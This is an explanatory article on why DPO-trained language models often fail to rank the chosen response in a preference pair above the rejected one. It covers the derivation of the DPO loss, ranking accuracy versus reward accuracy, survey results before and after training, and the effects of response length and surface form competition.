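# Why DPO-trained language models often rank their own training pairs wrongly

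## How DPO scores a pair of responses

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and a label marks the one raters preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a separate reward model on the pairs, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. In DPO, they instead train the language model directly on the pairs by minimising a single loss function, and the model generates no text during training.

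Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that DPO became popular in autumn 2023, once researchers had worked out suitable data and settings. Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, all released in 2025, used DPO or a variant of it. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model, but not the best one.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that models trained with DPO often fail to give the better response in a pair a higher probability than the worse one, even on the training data, although such training is commonly thought to teach this ranking. The explanation begins with the DPO loss, which depends on how much training has changed the probabilities of the two responses and has no separate term for their final values.

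### Preference pairs and the probability of a response

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. In the original recipe, developers sample both responses from the model they are about to train, and human raters pick the better one. Many projects instead reuse public datasets whose responses came from other models. Lambert notes that most DPO today relies on labels from a strong language model. Chen and colleagues point out that nearly all datasets record only a single rater's choice or the majority's, so a pair that split the raters 51 to 49 is recorded the same way as a unanimous one.

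A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and everything written so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these numbers, and its logarithm is therefore a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. No term in the sum can be positive, so an extra token never raises the total, and longer sequences tend to have lower log-probabilities. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) modifies DPO in an attempt to remove this bias.

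Suppose a model gives a chosen response of 80 tokens a log-probability of −120, and a rejected response of 50 tokens a log-probability of −100. The probability of producing either response word for word is tiny, around $10^{-52}$ for the chosen one and $10^{-43}$ for the rejected one. The useful quantity is the difference between the log-probabilities, −20, which means the model is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, times more likely to produce the rejected response than the chosen one.

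### From a hidden reward to the DPO loss

Raters disagree with one another and with themselves, so the method needs some account of how quality turns into votes. DPO takes the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the gap between two scores:

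$$p(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, the raters split evenly. A reward lead of 1 gives the better response 73% of the votes, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. This is a strong assumption, because the preferences between A and B and between B and C determine the preference between A and C. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), raters who prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7 must prefer A to C with probability of about 0.778, though real raters may not follow this rule.

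RLHF then looks for the policy that earns the most reward without straying far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which training starts:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalizes the policy for diverging from the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses that the policy itself generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as their distributions move apart. The setting $\beta$ controls how heavily each unit of divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few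 high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution. Write the penalty inside the expectation, divide by $\beta$ and flip the sign, and the task becomes to minimise the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big)$. The expression in the last bracket does not sum to one over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)$, turns it into one. The quantity to minimise is then a KL divergence plus a constant that the policy cannot affect, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. The optimal policy is therefore

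$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The optimal policy is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. With $\beta=0.1$, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The reference probability is still a factor in the formula, so even the optimal policy's ranking of a pair depends partly on how the reference model ranked it.

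Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. DPO avoids it by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $\beta\log Z(x)$ term they share cancels. The rest of each reward is the implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability of the response and the reference model's. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt, so dropping the $Z$ term changes neither.

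The last step is ordinary maximum likelihood. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and choose its parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ stand for the implicit rewards of the chosen and the rejected response under $\pi_\theta$. Each is $\beta$ times the gap between two log-probabilities for that response, the policy's minus the reference model's. For one pair the loss is

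$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(s^+-s^-\big)$$

Regrouping the four log-probabilities by model instead of by response makes the structure easier to see. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, define a policy margin $\Delta_\theta$ and a reference margin $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, each the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the model in question:

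$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the reward margin. (Chen and colleagues write the reference term the other way up, rejected over chosen, so in their version it carries a plus sign.)

This loss depends on the policy margin only through its difference from the reference margin. Multiplying that difference by $\beta$ gives the reward margin. At the start of training the policy is normally a copy of the reference model, so the reward margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.693$ on every pair, however well or badly the model ranks it. Rafailov and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. The default is also 0.1 in *DPO Trainer*, part of Hugging Face's widely used open-source training library. At that value, the policy margin has to grow by 10 to produce a reward margin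 of 1.

### Four measures of success

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive policy margin. Computing it requires only the trained model's log-probabilities for the two responses in each pair, not the reference model. Chen and colleagues, whose study centres on ranking accuracy, use it to examine the training algorithm and do not recommend it as a measure of model quality. They consider it more relevant in practice than a reward comparison because users receive samples from the policy, not from the ratio of the policy to its reference.

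Length-normalised ranking accuracy makes the same comparison after dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens in the response. This stops a response from losing just because it is long. It also changes what the result means, because the response with the higher average log-probability per token is not always the one the model is more likely to generate.

Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive reward margin. Hugging Face's trainer logs it as `rewards/accuracies`, next to the average reward margin, and it is usually the accuracy people see when they watch a DPO run. Calculating it requires four log-probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the reference model.

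All of these use fixed text. The responses were in the dataset before training began, and the model only scores them. Win rate works differently: the model writes its own response to each prompt, and a human or another language model judges whether it beats a response from some baseline. Zhang and Ranganath define it as

$$\text{win rate}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,p(y\succ y_0\mid x)\,\big]$$

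where $\pi_0$ is the baseline. The middle expectation separates it from the other measures, because it weights each response by how often the model would actually produce it. A dataset pair gets full weight in ranking accuracy and reward accuracy even if the model would practically never write either response. Chen and colleagues accordingly call win rate an on-policy metric and ranking accuracy an off-policy one.

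Win rate depends on the baseline, the sampling settings and the judge. In the original DPO experiments on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the human-written references about 61% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues also compared DPO with a model trained by PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. DPO won 47% of those comparisons when GPT-4 judged with a simple prompt, 54% when the prompt also asked for concision, and 58% when humans judged.

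### A worked pair

In the earlier pair, the chosen response had a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one had −100. Suppose those are the reference model's values, and that after DPO training with $\beta=0.1$ the policy gives the chosen response −118 and the rejected one −108.

| | Reference model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response (80 tokens) | −120 | −118 | +2 |
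| Rejected response (50 tokens) | −100 | −108 | −8 |
| Margin, chosen minus rejected | −20 | −10 | +10 |
| Chosen response, per token | −1.50 | −1.475 | +0.025 |
| Rejected response, per token | −2.00 | −2.16 | −0.16 |

The implicit reward is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the chosen response and 0.1 × (−8) = −0.8 for the rejected one, so the reward margin is +1. The loss has dropped from its starting value of 0.693 to 0.313, and the pair is correct under the reward accuracy metric.

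The pair counts as wrong under ranking accuracy because the policy margin is −10, which means the model is still about 22,000 times more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one. Training reduced that factor from nearly 500 million but did not reverse the order. The chosen response does have the higher log-probability per token, at −1.475 against −2.16, but this was also true before training, so it is not a result of DPO. Win rate can't be calculated from these six numbers, because measuring it requires sampling responses from the model and judging them.

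So reward accuracy measures how the policy has changed from the reference model, while ranking accuracy measures how the policy ranks the responses now. Meng and colleagues likewise observe that a correct reward ranking does not guarantee a correct likelihood ranking. A pair can also have a correct likelihood ranking but an incorrect reward ranking. If the reference margin had been +20 and training had shrunk it to +15, the reward margin would be −0.5 and the pair would count as a failure for reward accuracy, although the model still ranked it correctly. Before the first update, every reward margin is exactly zero, while ranking accuracy already equals the reference model's.

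### What the original claim promises

Rafailov and colleagues wrote that the DPO update "increases the relative log probability of preferred to dispreferred responses". Chen and colleagues quote this line as the most prominent example of a method that aims for high ranking accuracy. Read literally, it means only that the policy margin, which is the relative log-probability of the two responses, increases. In the worked pair, the margin rose by 10. Rafailov and colleagues do not say in that line how far the margin must rise or whether it must pass zero.

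A falling loss also doesn't guarantee that the chosen response becomes more likely. If training had moved the chosen response's log-probability from −120 to −125 and the rejected one's from −100 to −115, the margin would again be −10 and the loss again 0.313, but both responses would be less probable than before. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that, in the limit, pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero lowers the loss whatever happens to the chosen one. Hugging Face's documentation describes something close to this as normal, with DPO widening the margin mostly by making rejected responses less likely. Lambert shows a training run of a one-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the reward margin widens while the chosen response's log-probability drifts down.

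The chosen response's log-probability can fall even though the loss gradient has one term that raises it and another that lowers the rejected response's. This is possible because both responses share the same parameters. If $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, a small update on the pair changes the chosen one in proportion to $\|g^+\|^2-g^+\!\cdot g^-$. When the gradients overlap enough, this quantity is negative, and the term that lowers the rejected log-probability also lowers the chosen one by more than the other term raises it.

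*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this fall *likelihood displacement* and, through theory and experiments, traces the severe cases to pairs whose two responses are similar. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, so the lost probability must go to other responses, and the DPO loss depends on only the two in the pair. In experiments that trained a model to refuse unsafe prompts, some of the lost probability went to responses with the opposite meaning to the chosen ones, and the model became less safe.

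## Measured ranking accuracy before and after DPO

Chen and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) surveyed openly available language models and found that most preference-tuned models rank fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets, where guessing would get 50%. Later research builds on this work. *Rethinking DPO* lists difficulty correcting wrong rankings among DPO's known limitations, and *AMaPO* (2025), which proposes a DPO variant, uses ranking accuracy as the main measure in its analysis.

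### Fourteen models and six datasets

The survey's tables cover 14 models, although its text gives the number as 16. Ten are possible reference models. Some have only been pretrained, such as GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2 and Mistral, and others have also had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses. The other four are preference-tuned. Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B were trained with DPO, and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B-IT with RLHF. The largest models have about 7 billion parameters.

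Chen and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,000 examples from each of six datasets, whose labels have very different origins:

- HH-RLHF, from Anthropic: crowdworkers chose between two model responses in a conversation. The survey uses the helpfulness part.
- UltraFeedback: GPT-4 scored four model responses to each prompt.
- Alpaca Farm validation set: four people voted on each pair.
- Stanford Human Preferences (SHP): a Reddit comment counts as better than another if it appeared later and still got more upvotes.
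- StackExchange Preferences: the label depends on upvotes and on which answer the asker accepted.
- Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise: both the questions and the responses are synthetic.

The 60% in the headline finding covers scoring both with and without length normalisation. Without normalisation, the four preference-tuned models have ranking accuracies of 46% to 47% on HH-RLHF, 39% to 42% on Alpaca Farm and 23% to 24% on the SHP test split, all below chance, partly because chosen responses tend to be longer. With normalisation, the same models get 51% to 53% on the HH-RLHF test split and 53% to 56% on Alpaca Farm.

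The Alpaca Farm figures exclude pairs on which the raters tied. Chen and colleagues also scored the set with ties included, counting a tie as correct only if the model gave the two responses almost the same likelihood. This lowers the ranking accuracy of both DPO models from 42.1% to 36.4%.

The models also score almost the same on the HH-RLHF training split, where all 14 fall between 46.0% and 47.0%. GPT-2, released in 2019, is far weaker than either DPO model but scores slightly higher, at 46.8%. This supports Chen and colleagues' decision not to recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

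### The same models before and after DPO

A model that scores low after DPO may have scored just as low before it, so measuring DPO's effect requires both scores. For two of the models, the survey also includes the version from just before DPO. A Hugging Face team built Zephyr from Mistral-7B, and the Allen Institute for AI built Tulu 2 from Llama-2-7B. Both teams applied SFT, then DPO. The table gives ranking accuracy at each stage, without length normalisation, for the datasets that Chen and colleagues scored pair by pair.

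| Dataset | Mistral-7B | Zephyr after SFT | Zephyr after DPO | Llama-2-7B | Tulu 2 after SFT | Tulu 2 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, training split | 46.4% | 46.2% | 46.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 46.2% |
| HH-RLHF, test split | 45.8% | 46.2% | 46.5% | 46.3% | 46.7% | 46.1% |
| SHP, training split | 35.3% | 35.3% | 35.2% | 35.1% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| SHP, test split | 23.9% | 23.5% | 23.4% | 23.8% | 23.4% | 23.4% |
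| Alpaca Farm | 40.6% | 41.5% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 41.9% | 42.1% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | 77.4% | 78.9% | 79.6% | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.7% |

DPO changes each of these figures by at most 0.7 percentage points. On the HH-RLHF training split, Zephyr's accuracy goes from 46.2% to 46.5% and Tulu 2's from 46.3% to 46.2%. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, that is three more correct for Zephyr and one fewer for Tulu 2. With length normalisation, accuracy rises in some cases and falls in others, by at most 1.4 points.

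DPO did change how the models write. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that DPO raised the 7B Tulu 2 model's win rate from 73.9% to 85.1% on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges the responses.

The two RLHF models show a similar pattern on most datasets, though each is compared with its pretrained version, so the differences reflect all later stages of training combined. Llama 2 scores 46.3% on the HH-RLHF training split both before and after Meta's chat training, and falls from 42.1% to 40.2% on Alpaca Farm. Gemma goes from 46.6% to 47.0% on HH-RLHF and from 40.4% to 39.1% on Alpaca Farm.

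With 1,000 pairs and an accuracy near 50%, each figure has a 95% sampling error of about 3 points either way. The survey can rule out a jump from 46% to 60%, but DPO might still have raised accuracy by a point or two. Accuracy could also have stayed the same overall because training corrected some pairs and spoiled about as many others. The tables give only totals, but Chen and colleagues tracked individual pairs in training runs of their own.

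The synthetic dataset is the exception to the low scores, with accuracy between 65.9% and 79.6% without length normalisation. With normalisation, 13 of the 14 models score between 81.5% and 95.1%, but Gemma-7B-IT scores only 56.6%. The pretrained models do about as well as the tuned ones, so preference training does not explain the high scores. Without length normalisation, OLMo-7B, a pretrained model, scores 78.2%, compared with 77.7% for Tulu 2 after DPO and 75.4% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, the smallest in the survey, have the lowest scores without normalisation. A plausible explanation is that the better response in these pairs is often the more natural text, to which a good pretrained model already assigns a higher probability.

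### Why supervised fine-tuning barely changes the ranking

In the table, SFT changed ranking accuracy by at most 1.5 points from Mistral to Zephyr's SFT stage, and by at most 0.4 points from Llama 2 to Tulu 2. Both teams used general instruction data for SFT, so neither model was trained on the chosen responses in the pairs that Chen and colleagues later scored.

Many developers run SFT on the chosen responses before DPO. Chen and colleagues tried this with several pretrained models and found no significant rise in ranking accuracy. This did not surprise them, because such training gives the model no information about how the chosen response compares with the rejected one.

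The SFT loss for a pair is $-\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$, which does not include the rejected response. When the gradients of the two responses overlap, training on the chosen one also makes the rejected one more likely, so the margin may hardly change. Suppose SFT raises the log-probability of the chosen response from −120 to −110 and that of the rejected one from −100 to −92. The chosen response is now $e^{10}$ times more likely, but the margin has only gone from −20 to −18, so the model still ranks the pair wrongly.

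Combining SFT with DPO also makes little difference to ranking accuracy. Yuan and colleagues added an SFT term for the chosen response to the DPO loss and tried five weights for it. With the weight that gave the best win rate, 0.03, Llama-3-8B ranked 56.3% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, against 55.9% with DPO alone.

DPO therefore usually starts from a reference model that ranks many of the pairs wrongly, even if that model has already been trained on the chosen responses.

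### Pairs the models had trained on

The label "training split" in these tables is misleading because it refers to how the dataset's creators divided their data, and a given model may never have trained on either part. The before-and-after comparison depends on which data Zephyr and Tulu 2 were trained on.

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained Zephyr with SFT on about 200,000 GPT-3.5-generated dialogues from UltraChat, and then with DPO on UltraFeedback. Ivison and colleagues trained Tulu 2 with SFT on 326,154 examples from eleven sources, and then with three passes of DPO over a filtered version of UltraFeedback. HH-RLHF is not among the listed sources for either model.

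The HH-RLHF rows test transfer. DPO on UltraFeedback did not noticeably improve the ranking of Anthropic's pairs, which is a weaker finding than a failure on the model's own training data. On SHP, every model, including the pretrained ones, scores about 12 points higher on the training split than on the test split, so the gap probably reflects a difference between the two sets of pairs and not anything the models learned in preference training.

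The pairs are harder to sort this way for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT. Chen and colleagues point out that many models in the survey lack documented training data, and that they could not tell which preference datasets, if any, those models had already been trained on.

UltraFeedback is the obvious place to look for a failure on training data, since both DPO models trained on it. The survey does include it, with scores between 1.2% and 3.5%. Zephyr goes from 1.5% before DPO to 1.8% after, and Tulu 2 from 1.3% to 1.6%. These look disastrous next to 46%, but Chen and colleagues scored this dataset differently. Each prompt has four responses, and a model gets credit only if it puts all four in exactly the right order. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, so a random guess succeeds 4.2% of the time. (They used exact-order scoring for StackExchange too, which is why neither dataset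 is in the table above.)

Exact-order scoring is much harsher than pairwise scoring. Four responses form six pairs, so a model that swaps only the second-best and third-best responses ranks five pairs correctly, or 83%, but gets zero for that prompt under exact-order scoring. The models' scores are still below chance, so they do badly on this test as well, but the scores can't be converted into pairwise accuracies.

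To pass Chen and colleagues' test, a model must also correctly order the three lower-scoring responses in each set of four, but the DPO data contained no comparisons among them. Tunstall and colleagues reduced each set to one pair by taking the highest-scoring response as chosen and picking one of the other three at random as rejected. Ivison and colleagues did the same.

Yuan and colleagues computed margins on the whole UltraFeedback training split, about 61,000 pairs, for three versions of Llama-3-8B: the pretrained model, the model after SFT on UltraChat, and the SFT model after further training with SimPO. The SimPO version did best but still ranked about 45% of the pairs wrongly. With this many pairs, sampling error is well under a percentage point. However, SimPO trains on the average log-probability per token, while Yuan and colleagues measured the sum, so part of the 45% may come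 from this difference.

This result concerns SimPO, so direct evidence that DPO misranks its own training pairs must come from other studies. Chen and colleagues trained three model families on HH-RLHF and found that DPO rarely reversed a wrong ranking in the training data. Meng and colleagues measured how often DPO's reward ranking agrees with its likelihood ranking, and Yuan and colleagues give that figure as only about 50%.

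### Larger models and newer figures

Chen and colleagues' survey includes no models much larger than 7 billion parameters. It leaves out the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 that Ivison and colleagues had also trained with DPO. Llama-3-8B, from Yuan and colleagues' 2026 paper, is newer than the models in the survey but about the same size. The survey's 14 models do cover a wide range of smaller sizes. Their size makes almost no difference on HH-RLHF, but it does matter on the synthetic data, so the HH-RLHF result may not hold for every kind of pair.

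The survey also contains only two clean before-and-after comparisons for DPO, and these are not very independent because Ivison and colleagues copied Zephyr's DPO settings. Those settings include a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, which they describe as low but necessary for stable training. Longer or more aggressive training might change the rankings more.

One 2026 experiment shows how far the margins can move. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, which studies which training pairs keep influencing a DPO run, includes a GPT-2 Medium model trained on just 100 pairs from HH-RLHF. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports these averages over the 100 pairs:

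| Pass over the data | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Policy margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The average margin grew by about 117, although the chosen responses became less likely. Zephyr and Tulu 2 trained for only three passes over their data. Ranking accuracy cannot be calculated from an average margin. If 40 of 100 pairs had a margin of +60 and the other 60 had −20, the average would be +12, but the ranking accuracy would be only 40%.

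*AgenticGen* (2026) also reports accuracy before and after DPO, but uses a different metric for each. It describes a system that plans and generates video advertisements, with preference labels based on how well the advertisements performed. Its "preference accuracy" rises from 49.7% after SFT to 56.5% after DPO for choosing a strategy, and from 50.6% to 58.3% for writing a draft. The SFT figures are based on likelihood and show a model ranking at chance before DPO, much as the earlier survey would suggest. The DPO figures are reward accuracies, based on implicit reward, so the gains of about 7 and 8 points do not show that the likelihood ranking improved.

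## Response length and what a likelihood ranking can show

Without length normalisation, every model in the survey by Chen and colleagues does worse than guessing on HH-RLHF, Alpaca Farm and SHP. Most of this shortfall comes from response length.

### How length lowers log-probability

An extra token never raises a response's log-probability, so length alone can decide a ranking. Suppose a model gives the tokens of two responses an average log-probability of −2. A 50-token response then totals −100 and a 60-token response −120, so the longer one ranks lower even though its tokens are just as predictable on average. It would need an average of about −1.67 to tie. The total does not measure quality, so ten tokens of useful explanation can lower it as much as ten tokens of padding.

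This matters because raters tend to prefer longer answers, so chosen responses tend to be longer than rejected ones. In the human annotations behind *AlpacaEval*, an automatic benchmark for chat models, raters picked the longer of two outputs 64% of the time when the lengths differed by more than 30 characters. But the average difference can be small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen responses were about 2.9 words longer on average in the data it analysed.

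An average like this can hide large differences within individual pairs. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) removed every SHP pair in which one response was more than twice as long as the other, which left 110,000 of 199,000 pairs. SHP is an extreme case because its responses are Reddit comments, which people wrote at whatever length they liked. According to *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* by Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), its text runs up to 10,100 tokens, compared with 1,500 in HH-RLHF.

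### The same models with and without normalisation

The table shows what length normalisation does to the ranking accuracy of the two DPO models in the survey.

| Dataset | Zephyr, summed | Zephyr, normalised | Tulu 2, summed | Tulu 2, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test split | 46.5% | 50.9% | 46.1% | 51.4% |
| Alpaca Farm | 42.1% | 54.3% | 42.1% | 53.4% |
| SHP, training split | 35.2% | 56.7% | 35.3% | 59.3% |
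| SHP, test split | 23.4% | 42.5% | 23.4% | 45.3% |

Normalisation adds 4 to 5 points on the HH-RLHF test split, 11 to 12 on Alpaca Farm and 19 to 24 on SHP, where length also reveals more about the label. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, T5-base, to predict which response raters preferred, and measured how many bits of information about the label it could extract. It extracted 0.117 bits from the full SHP text and 0.066 from the difference in word count alone. On the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, it extracted only 0.037 bits from the difference in word count.

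For Alpaca Farm, there is a direct way to check how much of the below-chance result comes from length. *AlpacaEval* includes a rule that always picks the longer output, tested on about 650 examples that four people each annotated. These are the same human annotations that Chen and colleagues used. The rule agrees with the human majority 62.2% of the time, not far behind a single human annotator at 65.7%. A rule that always picks the shorter output would therefore agree about 38% of the time. (Chen and colleagues dropped ties, which would push this figure slightly lower, since any rule is right about half the time on a tied pair.)

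Without normalisation, the 14 models in the survey score between 39.1% and 42.1% on Alpaca Farm, slightly better than the shorter-output rule. Length is therefore enough to explain the whole shortfall below 50% on this dataset. The SHP test split has no shorter-output baseline, but all 14 models, from GPT-2 to the DPO models, score between 23.1% and 24.8% on it. Such similar scores from very different models suggest that the low scores come from the texts.

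Length does not explain why the normalised scores are so close to chance, or why they are 42.5% and 45.3% on the SHP test split. Meng and colleagues also used averages when they found that DPO's likelihood ranking agreed with its reward ranking on only about half of the training pairs, so the penalty on long responses does not explain that result either.

### The VPN example

Chen and colleagues list several HH-RLHF training pairs that a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model found hard to learn. In one, a user asks an assistant about VPN services and ends by saying they will check a review site. The chosen response is about 150 words of advice on comparing VPNs, while the rejected response is just "You're welcome."

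The reference model assigns the short reply a log-probability 457.6 nats higher than the long reply's. Nats are the units of log-probability when using the natural logarithm, so a difference of one nat makes a response $e$, or about 2.7, times more likely. A difference of 457.6 nats makes it about $10^{199}$ times more likely.

Spread over 150 words, this enormous number comes to about 3 nats per word, or a typical probability of about 5% for each word, so it does not mean that the model treats the advice as absurd. A fluent paragraph can easily score this far below a two-word stock phrase. Averaging per word would shrink the gap to a few nats at most, though the short reply might still rank higher because it is so predictable.

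During training, the DPO loss on this pair rose from 0.693 at the start to an average of 3.05 over three training runs, measured at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. A loss of 3.05 corresponds to a reward margin of about −3, so the model had moved further towards "You're welcome."

The label is also debatable. A short reply is reasonable because the user has not asked another question. The long reply recommends CyberGhost after saying it cannot recommend specific VPNs. The other hard examples are less odd, but length matters there too. In a pair about bath toys, the chosen response is a long list that breaks off mid-sentence, and the reference model assigns the much shorter rejected paragraph a log-probability 423.4 nats higher. Chen and colleagues note that the hard examples are substantially longer than the easy ones.

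### Should the score be normalised?

Chen and colleagues report both versions of ranking accuracy but doubt that the normalised one means much in practice, because it is unclear how anyone would sample from normalised likelihoods. Meng and colleagues argue that average log-probability is approximately the metric that guides generation, and that DPO's reward does not match it. They note that beam search and multiple-choice tests commonly rank options by this average.

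Averaging log-probabilities replaces $\pi(y\mid x)$ with $\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$, and the resulting scores are not probabilities. If a model has a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, all equally likely at every step, each response of $n$ tokens has probability $V^{-n}$, which normalisation turns into $1/V$. The scores of all $V^n$ such responses add up to $V^{n-1}$, which exceeds one when $n > 1$ and keeps growing with $n$. Without a limit on length, the scores have no finite total to divide by, so they cannot be turned into a distribution to sample from.

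Ordinary sampling picks one token at a time from the model's probabilities without adjusting for length, so in the earlier worked pair it would still produce the rejected response far more often, even though the chosen one has the better per-token average. Changing the temperature, which controls how random sampling is, changes the token probabilities but does not divide by length. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step and never compares complete responses.

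Beam search is the best case for Meng and colleagues' argument. It keeps a handful of partial responses, extends each one and discards the weakest. Finished candidates can have different lengths, and choosing the one with the highest summed log-probability would favour short text, so many implementations divide the sum by length. In the worked pair, this would favour the chosen response if both responses reached the final comparison. However, dividing by length doesn't change the order of unfinished candidates at the same step, because they all have the same length.

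Meng and colleagues sampled at temperatures from 0.5 to 0.9 for AlpacaEval 2 and used greedy decoding for Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. Neither test relied on beam search, so their description of average log-probability as the quantity guiding generation doesn't fit well with how their models produced text. An average may still be a good training target for other reasons, as they assume in their method, SimPO.

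Normalisation also leaves some length bias, but this one favours longer responses. On held-out data, Meng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.59 between response length and average log-probability for a DPO model. One likely reason is that later tokens are easier to predict because the model has more text to go on. When chosen responses tend to be longer, this bias can raise normalised accuracy for reasons unrelated to quality. The 54% on Alpaca Farm may therefore slightly overstate the model's ability to rank responses by quality.

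Results from multiple-choice tests don't settle the matter either. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) compared ways of scoring answers with GPT-2 and GPT-3. With the largest GPT-3 model, averaging raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a plausible continuation of a text, but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions.

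The sum of a response's token log-probabilities is the right score for comparing which of two responses a model is more likely to sample. It is a poor measure of whether the model has learned what raters like, because it depends so heavily on length.

### One good answer among many

A broader objection to ranking accuracy applies even when two responses have the same length. A model can answer well without giving a high probability to any particular good answer, because a good answer can be worded in many ways.

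Holtzman and colleagues call this *surface form competition*. In one of their examples, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A language model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", a sensible answer that isn't among the options. This leaves less for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can rank higher. Small changes in wording also affect the probability. When they asked GPT-3 to explain why a bar closed, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, although the two explanations are nearly the same.

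Longer responses have far more possible wordings. Suppose a model answers the VPN user with helpful advice 90% of the time, spread evenly over $10^{40}$ wordings, and with "You're welcome." 5% of the time. Each helpful wording has a probability of $9\times10^{-41}$, so the short reply is more than $10^{38}$ times as likely as any one of them. The model still gives helpful advice 18 times as often as the short reply. It would get this pair wrong under ranking accuracy, even though it usually does what the raters wanted.

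*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a formal measure of the competition. For each answer option $\ell$, let $G_\ell$ be the set of all strings that mean the same thing, including $\ell$ itself. The amount of competition is

$$\mathrm{SFC}=\sum_{\ell}\big(P(G_\ell\mid x)-P(\ell\mid x)\big)$$

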